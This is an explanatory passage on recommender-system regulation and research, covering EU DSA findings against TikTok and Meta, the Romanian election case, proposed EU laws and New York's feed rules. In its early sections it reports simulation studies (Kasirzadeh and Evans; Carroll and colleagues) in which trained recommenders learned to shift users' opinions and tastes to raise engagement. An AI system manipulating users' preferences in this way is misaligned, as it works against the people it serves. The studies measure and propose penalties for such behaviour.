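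Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. In their simulation, a system recommends 30 articles in a row to one reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five simulated readers is moderately left-wing and clicks on 30 per cent of left-wing articles, 25 per cent of centrist ones and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. The researchers also assumed that articles from the opposing side make readers more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance.

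A system that considers only the next click shows her left-wing articles throughout and gets 30 × 0.30 = 9 clicks. Suppose that each right-wing article raises her chance of clicking on a left-wing one by a tenth of its current value (the rate is invented). Ten right-wing articles then take that chance from 0.30 to the limit of 0.75, and the total is

$$10 \times 0.10 + 20 \times 0.75 = 16$$

The system loses two clicks at the start and gains nine afterwards.

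Kasirzadeh and Evans trained software that learned much the same strategy. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter, it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and this made the later left-wing ones more rewarding. It tampered with every reader except the centrist.

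A recommender system can have an incentive to tamper with users' opinions even if nobody intends it and the system has no record of those opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because his friends were in the photographs, so the system has identical data on both. The incentive exists as long as recommendations affect opinions and opinions affect clicks.

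A system can have this incentive without acting on it, so they also define when a system exploits it. It does so when it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no influence on people. This test is clear, but nobody can run it on live users because it needs a second system trained in that hypothetical world.

### Choosing a neutral comparison

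Tastes change anyway. If Ana discovers opera through her feed and loves it, few people would call her manipulated. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, therefore compare the tastes a person has developed under a recommender with those she would have developed without it. Ideally, that means the tastes of someone who could see everything on offer and choose freely. No such person exists, so they substitute someone whose feed is random. Their measure of the distance is

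$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}\right]$$

$x_t$ is the item the user picks at time $t$, $u_t$ is her tastes under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ is the tastes she would have had by then with a random feed. Each product is the item's value to someone with those tastes. Suppose Ana, after a year on a ranked feed, picks ten insulting posts and values each at 0.8. If she would have valued each at 0.3 after a year of random posts, the distance is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If she would still have valued each at 0.8, the distance is zero.

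Carroll's team trained several recommenders on simulated users and scored the items those users picked in three ways:

| Simulated recommender | By the user's current tastes | By her original tastes | By her tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

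The long-term system achieved the most engagement, but its users ended up with items they would earlier have found slightly worse than worthless. The short-sighted system also changed people's tastes, though less. The system with the penalty was trained on the measures in the last two columns, so its high scores there are expected. Its engagement is more informative, at 30 per cent below that of the unrestricted long-term system but only 8 per cent below that of the short-sighted one.

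All the results in the table come from simulations. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users drift towards tastes that suit what they expect the feed to offer. The researchers made users more predictable at two points in the range of tastes, so that a system would benefit from steering people there. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the system would act on this incentive, and that real settings may differ. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise built the weakness into their simulated readers before the software found it. Both papers show that the incentive can exist and that systems trained by ordinary methods can discover it, but neither is evidence that a particular platform's system has done so.

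A random feed is not neutral either, because it reflects whatever people upload. If one operator uploaded as many videos as everyone else combined, his videos would fill half the feed.

### Evidence from real platforms

In 2022, Carroll's team wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Direct evidence is still scarce, partly because, as Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out, platforms run large experiments all the time but rarely disclose them.

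The most relevant recent experiment tested a campaign against late-night scrolling. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how a large short-video platform promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to sleep, by raising the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. That group's late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week, and its overall use by 2.18 per cent. The increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

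Luo's team argue that the ranking had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. Because these users rarely saw such videos, the system collected little evidence of their interest and continued to show them few. When the campaign showed them more of these videos, users responded, and the system kept recommending related ones afterwards.

On this account, the system detected a taste that users already had, so the experiment is not a case of preference manipulation. It still confirms part of the mechanism on a live platform by showing that a temporary change in what people see can alter their behaviour, and that the ranking can turn that behaviour into a lasting change in the feed. It is also hard to distinguish detecting a taste from creating one, because someone who had always liked celebrities and someone who had come to like them that week could leave similar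 records.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) comes close to the comparison that Carroll's team proposed. In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, 2 million received randomly chosen posts instead of a personalised selection. The experiment measured how users interacted with toxic posts about minorities, so it did not directly measure whether the usual feed had changed their tastes. But it removes one practical objection, since a platform with 200 million users gave 1 per cent of them a random feed.

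The X experiment by Gauthier's team is better evidence that ranking can change minds, because some opinions moved to the right after people switched to the ranked feed. The shift would be preference manipulation in the sense used by Carroll's team if X's system gained something from it, but the experiment does not show whether it did.

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the "rabbit hole effect" of its main feed. The concern, according to Isola (2026) in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, is that the system keeps recommending videos similar to those a user has already watched, including harmful sequences about sadness, isolation or body image. The alleged breach is a failure to manage this risk, so regulators can act without settling whether the taste for such videos came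 from the user or from the feed.

### The Romanian election of 2024

Romania's 2024 presidential election is a much more concrete case of gaming. Călin Georgescu, an independent outsider, won the first round on 24 November. Romanian authorities complained that someone had manipulated TikTok's algorithm in his favour. On 6 December the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the result, relying partly on intelligence findings about Russian influence operations (Albert, 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*).

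A feed like TikTok's is open to this kind of attack because it draws most of its videos from accounts the viewer does not follow, so a candidate does not need a large following. If enough coordinated fake accounts watch, like and comment on a candidate's videos, the system can predict from their reactions that similar viewers will react the same way. It then shows the videos to real people, whose own reactions may spread them further without help from the fake accounts.

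The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) lists two subjects: TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content, and the risk that coordinated or automated accounts exploit its recommender system. The legal question is whether TikTok took adequate precautions, so the Commission does not have to decide whether fake accounts won Georgescu the round.

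Nearly two years later, the Commission had still not announced a finding. According to Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026) ("TikTok risks fines of up to 6% of turnover"), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Romanian journalists on 8 October 2026 that the investigation was open and that every other election in Europe now contributed evidence to it. Lupu (2026), in *Eșecul prevenției online în 2024* ("The failure of online prevention in 2024"), puts the maximum fine at almost $2 billion.

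The delay has allowed competing accounts to emerge. In September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish its results, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026) ("Brussels urged to publish the inquiry into the annulled election"). In November the Romanian party AUR accused the Commission and the national regulator of censoring campaign messages, according to Mediafax's *AUR acuză Comisia Europeană de implicare în cenzurarea mesajelor electorale din România* (2026) ("AUR accuses the European Commission of involvement in censoring election messages in Romania").

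There is reasonable public evidence that covert campaigns existed. Regnier said Romania's classified documents described massive disinformation campaigns amplified by bots, and TikTok reported removing six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. This evidence does not establish how many real viewers the ranking delivered to those campaigns, let alone how many votes changed.

Romania's authorities were also slow. Lupu reports that Slovakia, Luxembourg, Slovenia, Austria and Ireland arranged meetings with platforms before their 2024 votes, while Romania asked for one only after the first round. Romania's regulator replies that the Digital Services Act does not oblige countries to hold such meetings. According to Pingen's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission has been preparing a protocol for such crises since late 2025.

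### Whether published criteria help people game them

Anyone who knows which signals a ranking rewards can try to fake them. X's 2023 code valued a reply at 27 likes, so an operator with 100 fake accounts could see that the accounts should reply rather than like. Manipulators can also use negative weights. The same accounts could press "not interested" on a rival's posts, hoping that the system would predict the same reaction from other users.

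The weights are of limited use to an attacker. Each weight applies to a predicted reaction, so a hundred fake replies do not add a hundred reply weights to a post's score. They raise the score only if they lead the system to expect replies from real viewers. An attacker who has the weights knows which reaction to aim for, but not how to raise the prediction.

Publishing the cut-offs in spam filters is more dangerous than publishing what a ranking rewards. If a filter catches accounts that post more than 50 times a day, an operator who knows the limit can stay within it and open more accounts. It seems sensible to publish what the ranking rewards and disclose the cut-offs only to auditors, roughly as X did in August.

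Defenders of disclosure reply that professionals work out the rules anyway. A campaign can have its accounts like one video and comment on a similar one, compare the views, and repeat the test until the pattern is clear. Researchers can run similar tests, as they did when they audited YouTube and TikTok with automated accounts, but they usually have less money and stricter ethical limits. Ana will not run any tests. Secrecy therefore mainly hides the rules from people who would not have abused them.

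Romania's experience supports this reply. Before the vote, TikTok had published only a description of its ranking parameters, and keeping the rest secret did not prevent the campaigns that the Romanian authorities reported.

But the reply covers only attackers with resources. Suppose working out a feed's ranking rules costs €5,000. A presidential campaign can easily pay that, but a candidate for a village council will not bother. The campaign would therefore game the ranking either way, while the village candidate would do so only if the rules were published. Many small operators like this could together make a feed noticeably worse, even if each gamed the ranking only a little.

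Researchers could use X's releases to measure this, because the current system's weights were secret until 13 August 2026 and have been public since. They could compare coordinated replying before and after that date, although X's changes to the weights would complicate the comparison. No such study seems to exist. The release has attracted attention, and one Russian headline said that copying a link was worth 40 likes, which in effect advised users to ask their followers to copy links. It is unknown whether anyone gained reach by doing so.

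Disclosure can also expose a weakness that takes no skill to exploit, such as the boost for paying accounts in X's 2023 code. Readers had at least as much reason as manipulators to know about this boost.

### Whether knowing about influence helps people resist it

People who know why a post reached them might be harder to sway. No trial seems to have tested whether disclosing ranking criteria has this effect. The studies of Facebook explanations measured users' understanding and sense of control, neither of which is the same as resistance to manipulation.

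Researchers could test whether disclosure helps people resist manipulation by repeating Piccardi's experiment on X, which shifted people's feelings about the opposing party without most of them noticing a difference. They could tell half the participants that their feed contained extra hostile posts. If the feelings of that half changed less, disclosure would have built some resistance.

The sleep campaign is a reason not to assume the answer, because people who received its very plain message stayed on the app longer. The campaign's celebrity clips were not statements about ranking, but platforms deliver warnings through the same feed as everything else, and warnings can also be engaging.

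General disclosure also would not have helped Romanian voters recognise manipulated videos in November 2024. A true statement that TikTok takes comments into account would not have helped them identify a video whose comments came from a covert network. They would have needed specific information about the fake activity, and a platform cannot disclose activity it has not yet detected. TikTok's report on the six networks is dated 2 April 2025, more than four months after the vote.

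### What each remedy can do

| Remedy | Against preference manipulation | Against gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Reveal whether the system rewards long-term engagement, if specific enough | Help researchers and amateur manipulators, change little for professionals |
| Audits and data access | Can test for shifts if some users have a comparison feed | Can trace coordinated accounts, usually afterwards |
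| Popularity feed without profiling | Prevents tailoring to one person, may still steer everyone | May spread fake engagement further |
| Chronological feed | Has no score to raise | Keeps out most strangers, but not accounts the user follows |
| Filters and written requests | Preserve a record of what the user wanted | Remove only what the user or the software recognises |
| Third-party feeds | Depend on what the provider rewards | Give attackers more rankings to game, some with weak defences |

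Switching off profiling does not stop coordinated posting, and in a popularity feed it can help the people behind it. The ranking model by D'Ignazi and colleagues makes the reason easy to see. When a reader clicks on an article and highlights it, the article gains popularity points:

$$\text{own group's ranking: } 1+\eta, \qquad \text{other groups' rankings: } (1-\lambda)(1+\eta)$$

The bonus for highlighting is $\eta$, and $\lambda$ is the degree of personalisation, from 0 (everyone shares one ranking) to 1 (left, centre and right have separate ones). With $\eta = 100$, fifty fake accounts that pose as right-leaning readers and click on and highlight one article give it 5,050 points, while a real reader who clicks without highlighting adds one. The fake accounts' points count only in the ranking for right-leaning readers under full personalisation, but in everyone's ranking without it. The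 model contains no fake accounts and real platforms try to remove them, so this example illustrates the risk rather than estimating it.

A Romanian TikTok user who turned off personalisation in November 2024 would have switched from a feed based on her own behaviour to one based partly on local popularity, which coordinated accounts were trying to inflate. Keeping personalisation on is no safeguard either, because profiling can help a campaign's videos reach the viewers most likely to welcome them.

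Turning off profiling does more against the kind of tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated, which depended on testing each reader first. A system without personal data cannot plan a sequence for one particular user. It could still learn that a certain mix of videos makes the average user scroll more next month, and show that mix to everybody.

A chronological feed avoids both problems more thoroughly, because it predicts nothing and shows strangers' posts only when a followed account shares them. It is still vulnerable to flooding and to accounts that the user followed under an earlier ranking. It also protects only the person who chooses it. If 5 per cent of voters switch, a covert campaign can still reach the other 95 per cent, and the election result affects those who switched too. With excess use, by contrast, someone who cuts her own scrolling keeps most of the benefit.

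Written requests give platforms a record of users' original tastes that does not depend on their later clicks, an advantage the designers may not have intended. If Ana writes in January that she wants more of her friends' photos and fewer arguments, an auditor could compare her December feed with that request. But it would be a mistake to hold her to it, because she may have changed her mind for good reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise this objection to systems that rely on a fixed model of a user's preferences. Under such a system, someone who became interested in politics on her own would still get a feed without any.

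The most promising remedy for preference manipulation is therefore an audit with a comparison group. A platform could give a small random sample of consenting users a random or chronological feed for a year, survey them and everyone else about what they value, and give auditors the results. Some people would leave a random feed out of boredom, which would distort the comparison, and a year may be too short for tastes to diverge. Regulators can already demand explanations of how a platform tests its recommender system, so they could start by asking whether it has ever looked for shifts in what users value.

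## EU rules that make platforms change the feed itself

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act already require the largest platforms to look for harm that their feeds may cause and to reduce what they find. This duty goes further than the right to a feed without profiling, which a platform respects if it gives users a switch that is easy to find and remembers their choice. The duty to reduce harm also covers the default feed, which users see if they never touch the switch.

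The Commission proposed two further laws in autumn 2026, the EU KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, which would add more specific rules.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it means for the feed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large online platforms | Assess and reduce risks from the recommender system | In force, with three preliminary findings on feed design |
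| Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Platforms open to minors, except small companies | Keep minors safe, with detailed but non-binding guidelines | In force |
| EU KIDS Act | Platforms that recommend content to children | No recommendations based on engagement alone | Proposed on 17 September |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Businesses dealing with consumers | An off switch for features that encourage excess use | Proposed on 11 November |

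### Risk assessments

Article 34 requires very large online platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design or use of their services. These include serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and platforms must consider how their recommender systems affect each risk. One of the Act's recitals mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which may include adapting the interface and the recommender system.

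Neither article names a feature that a platform must remove. The law firm Slaughter and May says the scheme relies on "self-incrimination", because a platform must explain why it is dangerous and what it is doing about it. The Commission then decides whether that is enough. This approach can keep up with rankings that change every few weeks, which a list of banned features could not. But a company may not learn that it has done too little until the Commission objects, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that its own feed is fairly safe.

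According to Isola, TikTok acknowledges in its 2025 risk report that watching similar videos repeatedly may harm people even if every video complies with the rules. But the report gives a single rating to a category of risks that also includes dangerous challenges and extended use. The rating falls from medium-high to medium after accounting for TikTok's safeguards, and readers cannot tell how much of either rating comes from repeated recommendations.

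TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which means not showing similar videos in a row on subjects that may become harmful through repetition. The report does not state how much repetition TikTok allows. Its evidence for the lower rating is the removal of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos that break no rules, so the removals cannot show whether it works. The report also measures TikTok's user tools by how many people adopt them, not by their effects.

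TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, mentions an internal TikTok review of a control group, about 10 per cent of users, from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing this group with other users would be a good test of the changes, but it would also leave a tenth of users without a safeguard. In August, US senators demanded answers from TikTok about a 16-year-old in the control group who had taken his own life in 2022. A comparison group for an audit therefore needs consenting adults, and withholding a safeguard that the company already believes in is a poor choice.

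### Feeds for minors

Article 28 covers more platforms than Articles 34 and 35, because it applies to any online platform that minors can use unless a small company runs it. These platforms must take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. They may not show a user advertisements based on profiling if they know with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor.

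The article contains no instructions on how to rank a feed. In guidelines published on 14 July 2025, the Commission advised platforms to give more weight to what minors explicitly say they want than to what their behaviour suggests, and to give minors more control over their feeds. It also advised turning off by default features that contribute to excessive use, such as autoplay, push notifications and "streaks" (running counts that reward people for coming back every day).

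Platforms do not have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with Article 28. A platform that ignores them would need to show that it protects minors equally well by other means.

### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

The Commission issued its first preliminary finding on feed design on 6 February 2026, almost two years after it opened proceedings against TikTok. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. The Commission argued that some of these features put people into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spent on the app at night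 and how often users opened it.

TikTok already had tools for limiting screen time, but the Commission found them too easy to dismiss. Parents could set limits and restrict search terms through the Family Pairing tool, as Euronews' *TikTok's adictive design breaches EU law, Commission says* (2026) describes, but this took time and skill that not every parent has. The Commission wanted TikTok to change the app's basic design instead, such as by disabling infinite scroll "over time", adapting the recommender system, and introducing effective breaks, including at night.

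Kleinberg and colleagues' model helps explain why it matters that a break is hard to dismiss. In the earlier example with a moreishness of 0.8, the user gained 5 units while interested, then lost 4 by watching four more videos on impulse. A break that cut those four videos to two would raise the net benefit from 1 to 3 and shorten the session from 14 videos to 12. If the user swipes a reminder away on impulse, they still watch all four. But a break can also interrupt someone too early, while they are still enjoying the videos, so its timing matters as much as how hard it is to dismiss.

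TikTok called the Commission's depiction of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Business Recorder, *TikTok hit with charges of breaching EU online content rules*, 2026) and planned to contest the findings (Daher, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, 2026).

On 10 July the Commission reached much the same preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) names the same four features. It adds that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks to users' wellbeing and that its existing measures did not deal with them.

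The Amsterdam court made Meta remember a user's choice of feed but left the profiled feed as the default. A final decision on addictive design could matter more for Meta, because it could require changes to that default feed for users throughout the EU.

### The rabbit hole finding

The finding of 6 November also concerned TikTok, but this time the main target was the recommender system. According to Martin, officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based recommendations. They had deliberately studied videos that were legal and complied with TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". They objected to long runs of such videos, so TikTok could not have met the objection by deleting more videos.

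Martin reports that the investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and that psychologists, psychiatrists and design specialists helped them study some 20,000 videos. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", which suggests that regulators may be able to supervise a model nobody can read. The officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them, a common argument for keeping rankings secret too. Independent researchers cannot repeat the tests, although TikTok can examine the Commission's file.

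The Commission sharply criticized the existing controls, saying that dispersion did too little, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and "not interested" stopped working after a while. In its press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission blames the last problem on a ranking that puts viewing time ahead of a user's request to see less of something.

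The same button worked well in the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, where simulated users pressed it on every cooking video. The two results are compatible if the button works only as long as someone keeps pressing it.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, rely more on stated preferences, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. The first of these would make a large difference to Ana's cooking clips. With viewing time in the formula, the next clip still scored 1.00 and came first after she had pressed "not interested" once. Without viewing time, it scores

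$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 10 - 0.03 \times 20 = 0.10$$

and drops to fourth place. One click now does more than three did before.

The change has two weaknesses. First, TikTok learns from likes as well as viewing time, and someone who is miserable may like a video about sadness because it describes how she feels, without wanting a hundred more. The ranking could still fill her feed with similar videos, though more slowly. Second, many people watch without pressing anything. If they don't state any preferences either, the system has little left to personalise with, and their feeds would move towards whatever is popular. That might be worthwhile for a vulnerable teenager, but someone who enjoys obscure woodworking videos would lose a feed that suits them.

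A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that they distorted the platform's architecture and that users had "direct and intuitive control" over what they saw. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Act makes platforms themselves responsible for the negative effects of their recommender systems.

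### What may follow the findings

None of the three is a final decision. TikTok can reply in writing to the November finding, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides.

The Commission can also accept binding commitments instead of imposing a fine. It did so in August 2024, when TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a TikTok Lite scheme that had rewarded people for watching videos. In December 2025, the Commission closed the advertising part of the main TikTok case in the same way. In its November summary of that case, the findings on addictive design, minors' accounts and rabbit holes were still preliminary.

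Giving up a rewards scheme is much easier for TikTok than no longer using viewing time to rank the feed, because the scheme was an addition to the service, while viewing time is close to its core. An agreement on the feed would probably be harder to reach and monitor. The Commission would have to check that the ranking no longer uses viewing time even indirectly, for instance by predicting whether the user will close the app.

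### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would cover streaming services, games and smaller social networks as well as very large online platforms.

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal gives autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as examples in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). She is an adviser at EDRi, the digital rights association that filed the complaint against YouTube. Businesses would largely have to let users turn these features off, and Isola adds that the controls must be accessible and effective.

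Neither description mentions personalised recommendation, but both list examples, so a recommender system might still count as such a feature. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission had raised the possibility during its consultation of letting consumers choose the criteria for their recommendations.

If Article 17 covers only the way videos arrive, Ana could stop the next one from starting automatically, but it would still be the one she was most likely to watch. She could also switch off profiling on a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, but on a smaller one she might have no way to change the selection. The Commission could revisit the question later, because Article 17 would let it update the rules through delegated acts, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

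Other parts of the proposal would make it harder for platforms to undermine an off switch. Sibony and colleagues point out that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", which consumer law protects. A design that manipulates Ana into watching for another hour could then be unlawful even if she buys nothing. The proposal would also blacklist ten deceptive designs, including making it deliberately complicated to refuse and repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. Article 29 would prohibit businesses from using their interfaces to get around the new digital rules.

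*The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the proposed ban on manipulative interfaces would also cover practices that the Digital Services Act's ban on dark patterns leaves to other laws. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, a short time to redesign so many interfaces, according to the blog. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions.

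### The feed rule in the KIDS Act

The KIDS Act would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

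Much would depend on how regulators read "solely". Suppose a platform scores each video for a 14-year-old as

$$S = (1-a) \times \text{engagement} + a \times \text{stated interest}$$

where both parts run from 0 to 1 and $a$ is the weight on what she has said she wants. A ban on relying solely on engagement rules out $a = 0$, but a platform could set $a$ at 0.01. A dieting video that she is very likely to watch (0.9) but has asked not to see (0) would then score 0.891. A drawing video that she has asked for (1) but is less likely to watch (0.5) would score 0.505. The dieting video wins until $a$ reaches about 0.29.

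As officials described it, the binding rule is therefore weaker in one respect than the 2025 guidelines, which ask platforms to give users' explicit preferences priority over their behaviour. To get the same result, lawmakers could write that priority into the law or require platforms to show that a child's request to see less of something has a lasting effect. Outsiders could more easily test the second option, using copied accounts as Kaplan's team did.

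### Whether addictive features should be off by default

The Commission considered requiring businesses to turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but decided against it. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, its impact assessment lists disruption to business models and to consumers' experience among the reasons. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reported that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, presented the proposal as giving consumers "more choice and control".

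The dispute is about users who keep the default setting. Suppose 15 per cent of users would switch autoplay off if it came switched on, and 40 per cent would switch it on if it came switched off. Autoplay would then be off for 15 per cent of users under the Commission's rule and for 60 per cent under the alternative. The other 45 per cent would keep whichever setting they were given. These numbers are invented, but surveys and experiments have found that only a minority of users use optional controls.

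EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) called for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. The DSA Observatory (2026) made the related argument that rules aimed at individual decisions cannot address designs that wear users down over time. An off switch relies on users deciding carefully, which these features work by discouraging.

Starting with the features off is also practical, because users can correct that default more easily than a default of on if it does not suit them. Someone who likes autoplay will notice at once that it is missing and can turn it on in seconds, but someone who keeps watching out of habit may never think to look for the switch.

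The Commission's concern about consumers' experience has some merit, because many people enjoy these features and some would never find the setting. Its concern about business models is less persuasive. Platforms would lose a lot only if many people left autoplay off, which would suggest that some of its present use is unwanted, although inertia may also keep people from turning on something they would like. Still, the impact assessment includes the value of lost time in the €13.7 billion of annual harm that the whole package might prevent, so it is odd to treat a fall in viewing mainly as a cost.

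*TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, a summary of TikTok's submission to the consultation, reports that the company considers the science of digital addiction unsettled and screen time alone a poor measure of harm. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows that the second point is sound, but that point is not an argument against letting people choose whether a feature is on. TikTok also asked that platforms already under the Digital Services Act's risk rules be exempt from any new duty. This would avoid regulating the same feature twice, but users of the largest platforms would then get an off switch only if the Commission won a case under Article 35.

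Consultation respondents leaned towards EDRi's position. Of those who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred to let consumers opt in to such features. The figure excludes respondents who opposed action, and people who answer Commission consultations are unlikely to be typical users, so it is weak evidence of what Europeans in general want.

Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switch to cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors for permission to track them. Companies made refusing so tiresome that people blamed the privacy rules, and their frustration became an argument for weakening those rules. She fears awkward controls for addictive features will have the same effect.

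The comparison with cookie banners is a fair warning about bad interfaces, but it supports opt-in less clearly than she suggests. EU law already requires websites to leave most tracking cookies off until the visitor agrees, and companies use the banners to ask for that agreement. If autoplay were off by default, video apps would have the same reason to keep asking people to turn it on. An off-by-default rule would therefore need a strict limit on repeat requests. The proposed ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision could provide that limit if it covers users who close the request without answering.

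As a compromise, platforms could ask each user once, when they open an account, with neither answer selected in advance. In the trial by Allcott and colleagues, most people set a time limit when a survey guided them through it. A single question would probably have a smaller effect, but it would reach people who never open the settings and leave the choice to them.

In December 2023 the European Parliament called for a digital "right not to be disturbed", according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health law institute at Harvard. Under this right, attention-seeking features would be off by default. The resolution was not binding, and voters have since elected a new Parliament. But the Digital Fairness Act needs Parliament's approval, so members who still hold that view could try to amend Article 17.

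## Feed laws in the United States and China

New York and California bar platforms from giving minors a personalised feed until a parent agrees, the kind of default that the European Commission rejected in its Digital Fairness Act. China lets users of any age switch personalisation off, but it also tells platforms what to promote.

### What counts as an addictive feed

New York enacted its SAFE for Kids Act and California enacted SB 976 in 2024. Both laws restrict "addictive feeds", though neither definition requires users to be addicted. The New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023) defines a feed of users' posts as addictive if the platform selects or orders the posts using information associated with the user or the user's device. California's definition is nearly the same.

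Under the exceptions in New York's law, a platform may still show minors posts from accounts and groups they follow, search results, private messages, and the next item in a series by the same author. It may also use information that it does not keep linked to the user, unless that information concerns the user's past interactions with other people's posts.

A permitted feed does not have to be chronological. A platform could rank posts from followed accounts by total likes, because that number describes the post, not the reader. It could also fill the feed with posts that are popular across the country. A feed scored on the average user's reactions, like the earlier version of Ana's, would meet New York's rules, as it meets the EU's. An endless stream of popular videos is therefore not "addictive" under either state's law, although it could easily cause excess use.

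The New York statute is less clear about written requests. A platform that stores a 15-year-old's typed request for "more drawing, less dieting" is using information associated with her. The statute exempts requests for specific media or for particular authors and groups, but its exemptions do not explicitly cover topics. A platform could argue that a typed topic is a clear enough request. If that argument fails, New York will have restricted one of the better ways for teenagers to correct a feed, which the Commission's guidelines for minors encourage.

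### Parental consent and age checks

The New York Attorney General published final rules for the SAFE for Kids Act on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, they cover a platform if its monthly active users spend at least 20 per cent of their time on addictive feeds over any six-month period. A messaging app would be covered if its users spent 12 of every 60 minutes on a personalised feed, but not if they spent 10.

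A covered platform must establish that a New York user is an adult, or get a parent's consent, before showing an addictive feed. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains that the platform must first ask the minor whether to contact a parent. It must then tell the parent that the service works without the addictive feed. A minor whose parent refuses or never answers keeps access to the rest of the service.

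The statute also bars platforms from degrading the service for users who cannot have the addictive feed, unless compliance requires it. In the Meta case, the Amsterdam appeal court left open whether platforms may degrade service in this way.

The rules allow age checks to mistake up to 1 per cent of children aged 8 to 13 for adults, and up to 15 per cent of 17-year-olds. Minors mistaken for adults could keep the personalised feed.

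Adults also have to prove their age to keep the feed they already have. Platforms must offer at least one method that does not need a government document. Vielkind (2026), in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, quotes an executive at a company that can check age from an email address by looking up whether its owner has used it with mortgage lenders or utilities. It is a little odd that a law against inferring things about children from their data should lead companies to make such inferences about adults, though the statute requires platforms to delete the information used for the check afterward.

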